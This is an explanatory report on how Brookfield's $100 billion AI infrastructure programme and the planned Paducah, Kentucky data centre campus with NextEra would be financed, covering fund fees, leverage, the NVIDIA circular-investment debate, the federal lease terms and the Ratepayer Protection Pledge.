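# Brookfield's $100 billion AI infrastructure programme and the financing of the Paducah data centre campus in Kentucky

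## The campus, the companies and how such projects are paid for

The Paducah American Energy Hub is a proposed data centre campus with its own power plants and batteries, on federal land in western Kentucky. Its backers say the investment will total $100 billion, all of it private. Brookfield, the investment group that would build the data centre, mostly invests its clients' money, and developers of large infrastructure commonly borrow more than half of what they spend. The electricity side belongs to a different company, NextEra Energy, which has its own shareholders and lenders.

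The site is the former Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in McCracken County, where the government used to enrich uranium. NextEra and Brookfield announced their plan on 29 July 2026, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026). Brookfield is responsible for the data centre campus, which could draw up to 1.8 gigawatts of electricity for AI computing and is due to start opening in 2028 at the earliest, while NextEra is responsible for the gas-fired generation and battery storage to supply it. In the joint press release, Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus*, the partners said they still had to negotiate and sign the final contracts. They also told residents in Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the work was in its early stages.

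A second $100 billion figure comes from the programme Brookfield launched in November 2025 to acquire up to that amount of AI infrastructure around the world. Bruce Flatt, who runs the parent company, said in the joint release that Paducah would be "the seed of our plan", which suggests that some of the campus's cost will count towards the programme. The release gives no figure for the overlap. It would be wrong to add the two totals together or to treat them as one.

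### The parties and their roles

Two of the listed Brookfield companies matter at Paducah. Brookfield Corporation is the parent. Its interim report for the first quarter (Brookfield Corporation, 2026) lists interests in asset management, "wealth solutions" (insurance and retirement products) and operating businesses. The company merged with its affiliate Brookfield Wealth Solutions on 1 December 2026 under a single listed company, Brookfield Corporation Ltd., according to InsiderPost's summary of a regulatory filing, *Brookfield Corp completed a simplification of its structure* (2026).

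Brookfield Asset Management is the manager, which raises money from clients and invests it for them. Its parent owned about 73% of its shares at the end of 2025, according to the manager's annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*).

The partners have been inconsistent about whether the parent or the manager, Brookfield Asset Management, would act at Paducah. Flatt is chief executive of the parent, and Connor Teskey has run the manager since February 2026. The project's fact sheet (Paducah American Energy Hub, 2026) says in one place that Brookfield Asset Management would build and operate the data centre, and in another that "Brookfield" would build, finance and operate it. The annual report uses "Brookfield" to mean both companies together. *NextEra, Brookfield plan $100 billion data center at Kentucky uranium site*, in BIC Magazine, says Brookfield would own and operate the campus but also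 doesn't specify which company. It is therefore unclear whether the parent would invest its own money, or how much.

NextEra Energy, a Florida company, owns Florida Power & Light, the largest electric utility in the United States. NextEra's development arm, NextEra Energy Resources, would build the power supply at Paducah. The company says on its project web page, *Paducah American Energy Hub*, that it would develop and own the energy infrastructure and that the data centre would bear the cost. NextEra would finance the construction of the plants, and the campus would then cover that cost over the years, presumably through what it pays for power. The partners present this as fulfilling the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House pledge under which data centres are to pay for the power and grid equipment they need.

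Electricity would reach the campus through two cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their members. Big Rivers Electric Corporation generates and transmits power and sells it wholesale to three local distributors. One of these, Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative, serves more than 23,000 members in six counties of western Kentucky and would sell power to the campus at retail. Neither cooperative has a customer this large. According to figures in the release from Brookfield and its partners, Big Rivers now has a total capacity of 1,114 megawatts, and the campus at full draw would need about 1.6 times that. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (the Commission), the state's utility regulator, oversees both cooperatives and must approve their contract with the campus.

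Paducah Power System, the city's municipal utility, has about 22,500 customers. It appears in the documents as a "community supporter", and the partners give it no role in supplying or financing the campus.

The U.S. Department of Energy owns the land. It selected Brookfield to lease part of the site and NextEra to build and own the power generation. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the investment as privately funded. The government is providing the site and the transmission lines, water supply and fibre connections left over from the enrichment plant.

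### Whose money an asset manager invests

An asset manager earns its income from fees for investing other people's money. It sets up a fund, and pension plans, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and similar clients sign equity commitments, which are binding promises to supply ownership capital when the manager calls for it. When the manager finds an asset to buy or build, it calls some of the money. It eventually sells or refinances the asset and returns the proceeds to the clients. Brookfield Asset Management has more than 2,400 institutional clients and about 60,000 private investors. Clients of its long-term private funds typically commit for at least ten years.

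The manager collects a base management fee, which is a percentage of the capital, and carried interest, which is a share of the profit if the investment does well. According to its annual report, at the end of 2025 clients had promised about $63 billion on which the manager was not yet earning fees, and it expected about $630 million of fee revenue from that money once invested. That 1% is evidently a yearly rate, since total fee revenue for 2025 was $5.5 billion, or about 0.9% of the $603 billion on which the manager was earning fees at the year's end. Each $1 billion of client equity therefore brings in roughly $10 million a year, before any carried interest. Because the manager earns nothing on the $63 billion until it invests the money, it has a reason to look for large assets to buy.

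Brookfield's asset management business is growing quickly. The capital on which it earns fees had reached $672 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *Fundraised a Record $77 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Brookfield Asset Management, 2026). Brookfield Asset Management (2026) reported $864 million in fee-related earnings (roughly its fees less the cost of earning them) for the third quarter.

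Even so, the manager could not build the campus out of its own profits. Its distributable earnings (the profit available to shareholders) were $2.7 billion in 2025, and it intends to pay out at least about 90% of such earnings, which leaves perhaps $270 million a year. The manager invested $10.9 billion across all its infrastructure strategies in 2025, which is small compared with a $100 billion project.

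Some of the money is Brookfield's own. Brookfield Asset Management says it invests Brookfield capital alongside its clients', and Brookfield Corporation's assets include direct investments in and alongside the private funds. The distinction between Brookfield's money and clients' money is not always clear, because one of the manager's largest clients is another Brookfield company. Of the more than $110 billion the manager raised in 2025, $25.2 billion came from Brookfield Wealth Solutions, the insurance and retirement business that has since merged with the parent company. Still, clients usually provide most of the ownership capital in a Brookfield investment and would take most of the loss if it failed.

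### The order of repayment

A project's owners use its income first to pay running costs, such as staff, maintenance and electricity, and then to pay the lenders. Owners repay project debt from that project's income and secure it on that project alone. Brookfield Asset Management says it usually borrows for the long term, asset by asset, and mostly on a "non-recourse" basis. If the owner of a building defaults on a non-recourse loan, the lenders can take the building but have no claim on the owner's other property.

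Whatever is left goes to the equity investors, which are the fund and any co-investors. Co-investors put money directly into one asset alongside a fund. They usually rank equally with the fund and often pay a lower fee or none, but they are more exposed to a single asset. Brookfield's second energy transition fund, for example, closed in October 2025 with $20 billion for the fund itself and about $3.5 billion of co-investment.

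Some projects also use mezzanine debt, which owners repay after the main loans but before they take any money themselves. Brookfield also runs a series of funds for this kind of lending, the fourth of which had raised more than $4 billion by its first closing in October 2025. One group of Brookfield clients can therefore lend to a project that another group owns. No such loan appears in the Paducah documents.

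A small example shows what the order does to each party. Take a building that costs $1 billion, with $700 million of project debt and $300 million from the owners. Suppose that the lenders charge 6% interest and that the plan is for $90 million of income a year after running costs. (Both figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Income against plan | Income | Interest to lenders | Left for owners | Return on owners' $300 million | Return if owners had paid the whole $1 billion |
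|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above | $99 million | $42 million | $57 million | 19% | 9.9% |
| On plan | $90 million | $42 million | $48 million | 16% | 9% |
| 10% below | $81 million | $42 million | $39 million | 13% | 8.1% |

Borrowing raises the owners' planned return from 9% to 16%, but it also makes their profit more sensitive to changes in income. Because the lenders receive $42 million in all three cases, a 10% shortfall in income cuts the owners' profit by almost 19%.

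If a fund had supplied $100 million of the equity and co-investors the other $200 million, the fund's share in the planned case would be $16 million. A 1% management fee would take $1 million of that. In the bad year the fund's share would drop to $13 million, but the base fee would still be $1 million because it does not depend on whether the building met its plan that year. The manager's carried interest does depend on how the investment turns out.

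The table leaves out repayment of the loan principal. If the owners had to repay the $700 million in equal parts over 20 years, they would pay $35 million on top of the interest in the first year, for a total of $77 million. That would leave them $13 million in cash if income matched the plan, $22 million if it was 10% higher and $4 million if it was 10% lower. Each repayment would also reduce their debt against the building, so they would not be poorer by the full drop in cash, but they would have little cash to cover a shortfall in income.

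The proceeds of a sale are paid out in the same order. If the building sold for $900 million at the outset, the lenders would get back their $700 million and the owners would get $200 million of the $300 million they put in. A 10% fall in the building's value would therefore cost the owners a third of their money. If it sold for $650 million, the owners would lose everything and the lenders would lose $50 million.

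### Why lenders ask for a tenant and a power contract

Lenders to that building can never earn more than their interest, however strong the demand for AI turns out to be, so they are concerned with the chance of a bad outcome. Income could fall by a little over half before it failed to cover the $42 million. But a building with no tenant has no income, and a non-recourse lender cannot demand repayment from anyone else.

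This is why lenders look for offtake, a long-term contract to buy what a project produces. For a data centre, the buyer is a tenant, a company that rents space or computing capacity. With a signed contract, a lender can study the tenant's finances rather than guess what computing space in Kentucky will rent for over the life of the loan. In the example, a tenant that had signed for $60 million, two-thirds of the planned income, would cover the interest even if the rest of the building stood empty, but not the $77 million due once loan repayments are included. A lender might respond by lending less or waiting for a second tenant.

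The power contract matters because a data centre can't earn rent without electricity. Lenders need to know when the power will arrive, what it will cost and who will supply it if a plant is late. According to the fact sheet from Paducah American Energy Hub, the data centre could open as early as 2028 and the gas plant as early as 2032. If both kept to their earliest dates, the campus would need another source of power for about four years. Brookfield would also lease the land from the government, so its lenders could take security over the lease and the buildings but not over the land itself.

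The power plants also need committed buyers for their electricity. NextEra, too, borrows project by project. The general risks it lists at the end of the joint release include default on "project-specific, limited-recourse financing agreements", under which lenders can reach the owner's other assets only in circumstances the contract specifies. If the final contracts follow the announced roles, the tenant would pay Brookfield, Brookfield would pay Jackson Purchase for electricity, and the money would pass through Big Rivers to NextEra. Lenders to the campus and to the power plants would then ultimately depend on the same tenant or tenants.

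Each of these agreements is hard to sign before the others. A tenant will want a firm date for power, NextEra will want a customer that can pay for it, and the lenders will want both. At the announcement, the companies named no tenant and did not disclose how much of the investment they had contractually committed, according to The Energy Mag's *NextEra, Brookfield Plan $100B AI Data Center at Former Kentucky Nuclear Site* (2026). Until such contracts exist, a developer usually has to pay for design, permits and early equipment orders with equity, which in Brookfield's case would come largely from its clients.

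## November 2025: Brookfield launches its $100 billion AI programme

On 19 November 2025 Brookfield Asset Management opened the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund, with a target of $10 billion in equity commitments. In the launch release, Brookfield (2025) said that the fund, together with money from co-investors and "prudent financing", would acquire up to $100 billion of AI infrastructure. Investors had already committed $5 billion. They included Brookfield itself, the chip designer NVIDIA and the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund.

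Investors had therefore promised a twentieth of the $100 billion by the day of the launch. Brookfield set no date for reaching the full amount, and in the release's legal notice it classed its fundraising targets as forward-looking statements, which actual results might not match. Brookfield also said in the release that it had already invested $100 billion in digital infrastructure and clean power. Those investments appear to be separate from what the programme would acquire.

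None of the named investors disclosed how much it had put in, and Connect CRE, a property news site, called their contributions "unspecified". Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $5 billion was Brookfield's own money. NVIDIA and the Kuwaiti fund joined as limited partners, according to New Project Media (2025), a news service that covers energy and data centre projects. Limited partners supply capital and share in the profit but leave the choice of assets to the manager.

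Brookfield already ran infrastructure and energy transition funds that could own data centres and power plants. In an interview for ION Analytics' *Brookfield’s wide-ranging AI infrastructure strategy*, Sikander Rashid, Brookfield's head of AI infrastructure, said it needed a new fund because AI projects are so large that a general fund would risk having too much of its money in one sector. A dedicated fund lets clients choose how much of that risk to take, but investors in it give up the protection of a more varied portfolio.

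### What the fund would buy

Brookfield named four areas for investment:

- AI factories, which are data centres packed with AI chips. Most would follow a reference design (a standard blueprint) from NVIDIA, for buildings ready to take its Vera Rubin generation of chips.
- Power equipment "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's own site, so that a data centre does not have to wait for a grid connection. A $5 billion agreement with the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy was the first investment here.
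- Computing infrastructure, including complete systems for governments and large companies.
- "Strategic adjacencies and capital partnerships", a loose category. In an earlier white paper Brookfield had used it for fibre connections, cooling, chip manufacturing and robotics.

It did not say how the money would be divided among them. The Real Deal's *Despite bubble fears, Brookfield tees up $10B AI infrastructure fund* (2025), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, said most of the capital would go to new construction on undeveloped land. That is riskier than buying finished data centres, because the owner spends money for years before collecting any rent.

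As a safeguard, Brookfield says the fund will give priority to investments with "highly creditworthy counterparties and contracted cash flows". But the release sets no minimum credit rating or share of income that must be under contract. How strict the safeguard is will depend on how Brookfield treats customers such as AI laboratories and "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent out access to them. Many of these customers have short credit histories. S&P Global rates CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, at B+, which is below investment grade (the level at which rating agencies consider default unlikely). The Dutch bank NIBC, a large lender to digital infrastructure, has said it won't currently finance a big AI facility whose only anchor customer is a neocloud.

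According to ION Analytics, Rashid answered that a weaker company often has full or partial support from a stronger one. Rashid's concern is whether the contract is long-term and "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. This is reasonable if the stronger company has signed a guarantee. But the article's examples of support include looser arrangements, such as NVIDIA's backing of CoreWeave and Amazon's shareholding in the AI laboratory Anthropic, and a shareholder has no duty to pay the rent of a company it part-owns.

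Brookfield also planned to take on the neocloud's role itself through Radiant, a company it launched with the fund to own NVIDIA chips and sell computing services. In its white paper *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025), Brookfield said that major chip generations were being replaced every 12 to 18 months and that it sought take-or-pay contracts of four or five years for chips. Lenders would presumably want to be repaid within the contract term. Repaying the $700 million loan in the earlier example over five years rather than 20 would take $140 million a year instead of $35 million, before interest. Chips therefore have to earn far more per dollar of cost in their early years than buildings do.

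### From $10 billion to $100 billion

The fund's $10 billion would be a tenth of the programme, and the other $90 billion would have to come from elsewhere. The more of that lenders provide, the less has to be equity. The table assumes that the fund reaches its target and the programme reaches $100 billion.

| Debt as a share of cost | Debt | Equity needed | Equity from outside the fund | Owners' loss if assets fall 10% in value |
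|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion | 25% |
| 70% | $70 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | 33% |
| 75% | $75 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion | 40% |
| 80% | $80 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| 90% | $90 billion | $10 billion | none | 100% |

Brookfield has not published a debt-to-equity ratio. A source close to the matter told New Project Media that Brookfield would borrow three dollars for each dollar of equity, which corresponds to the 75% row, and would raise the debt project by project. The source called this structure "standard but fairly more prudent". At that stage, Brookfield had not appointed any banks or begun to seek loans.

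That ratio is in line with the market. Lev, a property finance company, says construction loans in 2026 typically cover 60% to 80% of the cost of data centres that already have a tenant.

Developers can borrow more by adding mezzanine debt. Compute Law Blog describes a $340 million campus with a main loan of $220 million and $70 million of mezzanine debt, which together make up 85% of the $340 million. Lenders might accept 90% for a building with a long lease to one of the richest technology companies, but a 10% fall in value would then wipe out the owners' equity. Reaching 90% across a whole programme, much of it new construction, would be harder.

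The holding company that owns a data centre project can also borrow, and this debt is less visible than the project's own. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, describes such loans. They are secured on the holding company's shares in the project and repaid from whatever cash the project distributes after meeting its own debts. If each project in Brookfield's $100 billion programme borrowed 70% of its cost, and holding companies then borrowed $10 billion against their stakes, the projects would still report $30 billion of equity, but investors would have supplied only $20 billion of it. A project's debt ratio may therefore understate the borrowing behind it. Brookfield has not announced loans of this kind for the programme.

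Brookfield may have less trouble finding lenders than one would expect for sums this large. New Project Media noted that, at the time of the launch, Oracle was raising loans of $38 billion, $18 billion and $10 billion for data centres in four states. Together these come close to the $75 billion Brookfield would need, but they had a named company behind them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* says that a $30 billion financing package would have been unprecedented five years ago and is now one of many.

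The co-investment looks more demanding. At 75% debt, outside investors would have to add $1.50 for every dollar in the fund, and at 70% they would have to add $2. Brookfield's second energy transition fund had raised $20 billion by its close, plus $3.5 billion of co-investment, or less than 18 cents per dollar. At that ratio, the AI fund and its co-investors would have $11.75 billion of equity, enough for $47 billion of assets at 75% debt. The comparison is imperfect, since co-investors often join when a particular asset comes up, and the energy fund may add more of them later. A large AI campus also gives them more to invest in. But to reach $100 billion, Brookfield would need a much higher ratio of co-investment than the energy fund had at its close, or equity from its other funds.

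Rashid conceded in 2026 that capital might run short in the following 12 to 18 months, but said "adjustments to the cost of capital" could resolve the shortage (Walker, 2026, *Brookfield’s vision for the ‘backbone of AI’*). Such adjustments would mean that investors and lenders ask for higher returns, leaving less for everyone else in the project.

### NVIDIA as investor and supplier

NVIDIA stands to profit from the fund twice. As a limited partner it would share in the fund's returns, and as a chip designer it would sell to the data centres that the fund builds. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in the launch release that Radiant was building its cloud service to an NVIDIA blueprint. (Huang resigned in November 2026, as NVIDIA announced.)

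The sales could be worth much more to NVIDIA than the investment. Brookfield estimates in its white paper that computing hardware makes up as much as half of the capital cost of a new AI data centre. If the programme reached $100 billion, each dollar in the fund would support ten dollars of assets, up to five of which might go on hardware, though not all of it from NVIDIA. NVIDIA could then profit from the programme even if the fund's returns disappointed, while Brookfield's other clients have no chip sales to make up for a poor return.

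Critics call deals like this circular. Fortune (2025) described several such deals, in which NVIDIA invested in its own customers or lent them money, and warned that investors might overestimate the real demand for AI as a result. If a supplier gives a customer $1 billion and the customer spends it on the supplier's products, the supplier's sales rise by $1 billion without any new money from outside. Technology companies did this in earlier bubbles, and it made the losses worse when they burst. Fortune added that such financing seemed to account for a fairly small share of NVIDIA's revenue.

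NVIDIA replied in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts the same month that Brookfield launched its fund. According to AllMind's *Nvidia hits back at short seller as leaked memo goes public*, the company said that its investments in customers were small compared with its total sales, and that customers paid for chips in about 53 days, not over several years as under vendor financing. Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, two investors known for betting against companies, countered that NVIDIA might still be propping up loss-making buyers that relied on debt and off-balance-sheet structures.

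The 53-day figure rebuts the charge that NVIDIA lends to customers by letting them pay late, but it doesn't show where the customers get the money. A neocloud can pay promptly with cash it raised from NVIDIA, or from lenders reassured by NVIDIA's involvement. Morningstar analysts thought NVIDIA could plausibly push extra chips onto a company it part-owned to meet a quarterly target, but did not believe it was doing so. They pointed out that NVIDIA had promised to cover any unused capacity at CoreWeave, so it would hurt itself by selling CoreWeave more chips than it needed.

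Both the argument and NVIDIA's holdings had grown by the fund's first anniversary. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy*, Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026) counted at least 293 deals since 2023 and a portfolio worth more than $100 billion. Some investors told the newspaper or had argued publicly that weakness at one company could spread to the others. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company was proud of supporting the industry and would be disciplined about future deals.

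In its November 2026 financial stability report, the US Federal Reserve raised concern about chip designers that guarantee a minimum resale value for chips pledged as loan collateral, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Fed said that when these companies also own shares in the borrower, the financing is circular, and their losses in a downturn could be far larger than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, counted $3 trillion in AI commitments that large technology companies do not record as debt, including leases, supply contracts and guarantees.

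The direct form of the criticism is weak if Brookfield's programme reaches its full $100 billion. NVIDIA shares an initial $5 billion commitment with other investors, so its own part must be less than 5% of the total, and nearly all the money for chips would come from others. The indirect form is harder to dismiss. NVIDIA's name may persuade clients and lenders to join. If demand then fell short, NVIDIA would already have been paid for the chips, while clients would own, and lenders would have lent against, equipment that nobody wanted to rent. Long contracts with customers that do not depend on NVIDIA's money would largely resolve this objection, but Brookfield named no such customers at the launch.

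### Brookfield's case for demand

Brookfield had addressed fears of a bubble three months before the launch, in its August 2025 paper *Building the Backbone of AI*. It estimated that AI would require more than $7 trillion of infrastructure over ten years: $4 trillion for chips and other computing equipment, $2 trillion for AI factories, and $500 billion each for power and the adjacent businesses. It expected the power capacity of AI data centres to grow from about 7 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 82 gigawatts in 2034, or about 28% a year. The company saw "little risk of overbuilding" because demand would exceed planned supply even under much lower forecasts.

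AI models keep getting cheaper to run, so the same work needs fewer chips. Brookfield answered this objection with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. As a modern example, Brookfield cited electricity, whose real price fell by about 65% over 70 years while consumption rose about fifteenfold, so total spending grew roughly fivefold.

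This outcome depends on how strongly users respond to lower prices. After a 65% price cut, consumption has to almost triple to keep spending level. According to the white paper, the price OpenAI charged developers fell by 99% in 18 months, and at that rate usage must grow a hundredfold to keep revenue level. Even then, a landlord might see little of the growth, because some of the price cut came from chips and software that do more work with the same building and power. Electricity demand also had seven decades to grow as households acquired refrigerators and air conditioning, whereas a lender to a data centre needs the demand to arrive within the life of the loan.

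Brookfield's better evidence is the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, which it showed rising from $239 billion in 2024 to an expected $325 billion in 2025. Cleary Gottlieb cites a later Goldman Sachs estimate of $5.3 trillion in capital spending from 2025 through 2030, up from $4.5 trillion before companies reported their first-quarter 2026 results. On those numbers, $7 trillion over a decade is not extravagant. But they measure only how much companies are building, and construction can grow faster than the income meant to pay for it. According to 樊, the Fed noted that data centre investment might soon outpace the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, but also that the largest cloud companies had strong cash flows and so had needed less debt to pay for it, at least until 2026.

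The $7 trillion figure is hard to check. Of the white paper's 26 endnotes, 15 cite Brookfield's own research or estimates. One endnote gives the period covered as 15 years (about $470 billion a year), but the main text gives it as ten ($700 billion a year). Brookfield (2026) repeated the ten-year version in a later infographic but moved $500 billion from computing equipment to adjacent businesses without explaining the change.

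If investors accept the forecast, Brookfield gains clients for the fund. If the fund raised its full $10 billion, it would earn Brookfield around $100 million a year in base fees, before any carried interest. That is less than 2% of the manager's fee revenue in 2025, and co-investors, who pay lower fees, would add little. Brookfield has more to gain from the growth of the business as a whole. Rashid told Walker that it was "reasonable" to want to triple a $100 billion AI business within five years.

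Other Brookfield companies could also benefit. Brookfield owns data centre developers on three continents and controls Westinghouse, which supplies the nuclear power industry. Rashid said Brookfield could bring its own power to any AI factory. The fund might therefore buy from businesses that other Brookfield clients own, and its investors would then want to know who had set the price. Brookfield has committed its own money to the fund, so it too would lose money if the forecast proved wrong, but clients outside the fund cannot judge how much it has at stake without knowing the size of that commitment.

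## November 2025 to July 2026: the Energy Department offers the Paducah land and chooses developers

On 4 November 2025, two weeks before Brookfield launched its fund, the Department of Energy invited companies to build AI data centres on its land at Paducah. It offered long-term leases for projects "solely funded by the applicants", according to the department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* (2025). Almost nine months later, it chose Brookfield and NextEra.

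### Why the department offered this site

The department had listed 16 federal sites in April 2025 as possible data centre locations, and that July it narrowed the list to four: Paducah, the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a nuclear history. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, took this as a sign that the government wanted to revive the nuclear industry as well as build AI data centres.

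The government owns all of the roughly 3,550 acres at Paducah, so a developer could get a large industrial site from a single landlord. The plant there enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2013, which took a lot of electricity and water. It had an electrical capacity of 3,000 megawatts and still has a permit to draw 30 million gallons of water a day from the Ohio River, according to summaries of the bidding documents posted with the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. The site also has fibre connections and roads.

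The existing power lines may be less useful than expected from the 3,000-megawatt figure. *Paducah data center solicitation issued by DOE* (Barber, 2025) reported that the U.S. Department of Energy expected the three lines beside the available land to support more than 500 megawatts. The campus could draw 1,800 megawatts. In July 2026 Brookfield and its partners described the site as "already equipped with transmission capacity", but the department said the same day that NextEra would upgrade the lines.

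Much of the site is also contaminated. The department expects the clean-up to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Federal government to turn western Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, published in West Kentucky Star. The work includes treating a large plume of polluted groundwater.

### The terms of the Request for Offers

The department offered about 785 acres, less than a quarter of the site. Applicants had until 30 January 2026 to respond. They would have to build, operate and eventually dismantle their facilities, and arrange their own connection to the grid. The site lies outside any utility's certified territory, so they presumably had to find a utility willing to serve it. The department did not intend to contribute money, but it would provide some site services if the tenant reimbursed it.

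The public summaries don't make clear who would pay if builders found old contamination. Perkins Coie describes the government's lease terms as "as is, where is", meaning that the tenant accepts the land in its present condition. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), its solicitation for Oak Ridge, requires a tenant to survey the land at the start, pay to prepare it for building, and return it in the condition it was in when the lease began. If the Paducah lease is similar, Brookfield would have to clean up any pollution it caused, but not all the contamination left by uranium enrichment. That older contamination could still cause delays and add to construction costs.

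According to the summaries, the department weighted four criteria equally: the project's chances of success, the applicant's experience, its budget and financing, and its plans for permits and siting.

Applicants also had to be US entities with majority domestic ownership and to pass a national security review. Any later transfer of lease rights to a company under foreign influence would need the department's written consent. This could affect how Brookfield raises money, since its clients include foreign governments' investment funds, such as the Kuwait Investment Authority. These rules might apply to a large co-investment in the campus but not to a small passive holding through a fund, though the summaries give no threshold.

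The department said it would look favourably on proposals that combined AI with new nuclear power, and then chose one based on gas and batteries. It has not explained why, but Perkins Coie had pointed out that new nuclear plants take far longer to build than data centres. The solicitation also allowed phased projects like Brookfield and NextEra's, in which the data centre opens before its power plant.

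### What a federal lease means for lenders

Brookfield's lenders would depend heavily on the lease because the land would not be part of their security. If a borrower defaults, the lender can take over as tenant or find another company to do so, and the new tenant must pay the rent and follow the lease. If the lease ends, the lender loses most of its security. Lenders therefore usually want the landlord to warn them before ending a lease and to give them time to fix the tenant's breach. They also want the lease to last well beyond the loan.

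The length of the lease could be a difficulty at Paducah. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026), signed on 4 May, states that the department planned to lease the 785 acres under the Hall Amendment, which covers property at nuclear sites that the department is closing or reconfiguring. The form also exempted the lease from further environmental review, 12 weeks before the department announced the tenant. The law, as published by OpenJurist, limits such leases to ten years, but the energy secretary may add an option to renew for longer if that would serve national security or the public interest.

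A ten-year lease signed at the end of 2026 would expire in 2036, only four or five years after the expected end of construction. In the earlier example of a $700 million loan repaid in equal parts over 20 years, the borrower would still owe $350 million after ten. A lender would want the tenant to have a renewal option it could exercise without further permission. The department offered weaker terms for its Idaho site, allowing ten or more years of operation "with renewals considered upon formal review", according to Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm.

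The Oak Ridge terms show what else a lender might have to negotiate. Tenants there need the government's written approval to pledge the lease, the project's ownership or its net cash flows as collateral, and project lenders normally want all three. The government could end the lease in circumstances still to be defined. When the lease ends, it could make the tenant remove the buildings or keep them without paying for them. The solicitation still expects tenants to seek loans.

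The Oak Ridge tenant must also show, by the day it signs the lease, that it has or will have all the money the project needs, but lenders are unlikely to commit before the lease is signed. The department says it would accept a guarantee from the parent company, but this would put the parent's other assets at risk, which Brookfield usually avoids by borrowing on a non-recourse basis. Audited accounts showing enough resources might also satisfy the department. Perkins Coie said it was not yet clear whether developers would find the lease terms at the four sites commercially acceptable.

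The public knows which parcel at Paducah is to be leased, the law the department planned to use and the tenant's general duties. The July and August announcements don't give the rent, lease length, renewal options, termination clause or lenders' rights. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (4 August 2026) says the development "will sit on" leased land, but it doesn't show that Brookfield had signed a lease. Six days earlier, the companies had said that the final contracts still had to be negotiated. When the department signed a lease at Paducah with General Matter, a uranium enrichment company, it announced the signing and the size of the site, 100 acres, in *Energy Department Turns Liabilities Into Assets*.

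The project would need at least 315 acres beyond the federal parcel. Its fact sheet allots 600 acres to the data centre, 200 to the gas plant and 300 to the batteries, a total of 1,100. Paducah American Energy Hub told residents that the power equipment would probably be "located nearby". If NextEra bought private land for this equipment, its lenders could take a mortgage on the land as well as the plant.

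### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 24 February 2026, while the department was considering offers, President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Brookfield and NextEra would later cite. According to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*, seven companies signed it on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

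Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and to pay for all the new grid equipment that serves their data centres. They also agree to "voluntarily negotiate" separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not".

That last promise matters most for financing. It resembles the take-or-pay contracts that Brookfield wants from its own customers, except that here the data centre must pay. A power plant's lenders would welcome such a contract because the plant would earn money even if the computers stood idle. But for the campus's investors, it would be a fixed cost. If Brookfield signed on those terms and then lost its tenant, it would still owe the power bill, and equity investors would bear the loss first.

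The proclamation calls the pledge national policy, but sets no penalty for breaking it and puts no agency in charge of enforcement. Perkins Coie, in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes it as "industry self-commitment" in place of new legal requirements. Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that Trump added almost 200 signatories on 23 July. Critics said that a voluntary promise was closer to a photo opportunity, and energy experts questioned how much the pledge would protect households.

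Supporters sometimes describe the promise as stricter than it is. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, said that everyone building and powering data centres "will be required" to cover their own costs, according to the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026). In the same collection, the chief executive of the utility company PPL pointed more precisely to "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs" that his company's utilities had already adopted. A utility can enforce a tariff or a contract, so to be binding at Paducah, the promise would have to be in the power contract that goes before the Commission.

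Brookfield and NextEra were not among the pledge's original seven signatories. In their July release, they said the project fulfilled the pledge but did not say whether either company had signed it.

### How Portsmouth's financing differs

The department's other former enrichment plant, at Portsmouth in southern Ohio, got a data centre project before Paducah did. Portsmouth was on the list of 16 sites but not among the four the department chose in July 2025. In March 2026 the department announced a partnership there with SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, its affiliate SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* gives the project's main figures.

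| | Portsmouth | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 10 gigawatts | Up to 1.8 gigawatts |
| New gas generation | 9.2 gigawatts | Up to 2 gigawatts |
| Companies building the power supply | SB Energy and AEP Ohio | NextEra |
| Funding disclosed for the gas plants | $33.3 billion from Japan | None separately |
| Funding disclosed for the grid | $4.2 billion | None separately |
| Total announced | Not given in the report | $100 billion |

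The Japanese funding comes under a trade and investment agreement between Japan and the United States. It equals about $3.6 billion per gigawatt of gas generation. At that rate, NextEra's 2 gigawatts would cost a little over $7 billion, though the funding may not match the construction cost exactly.

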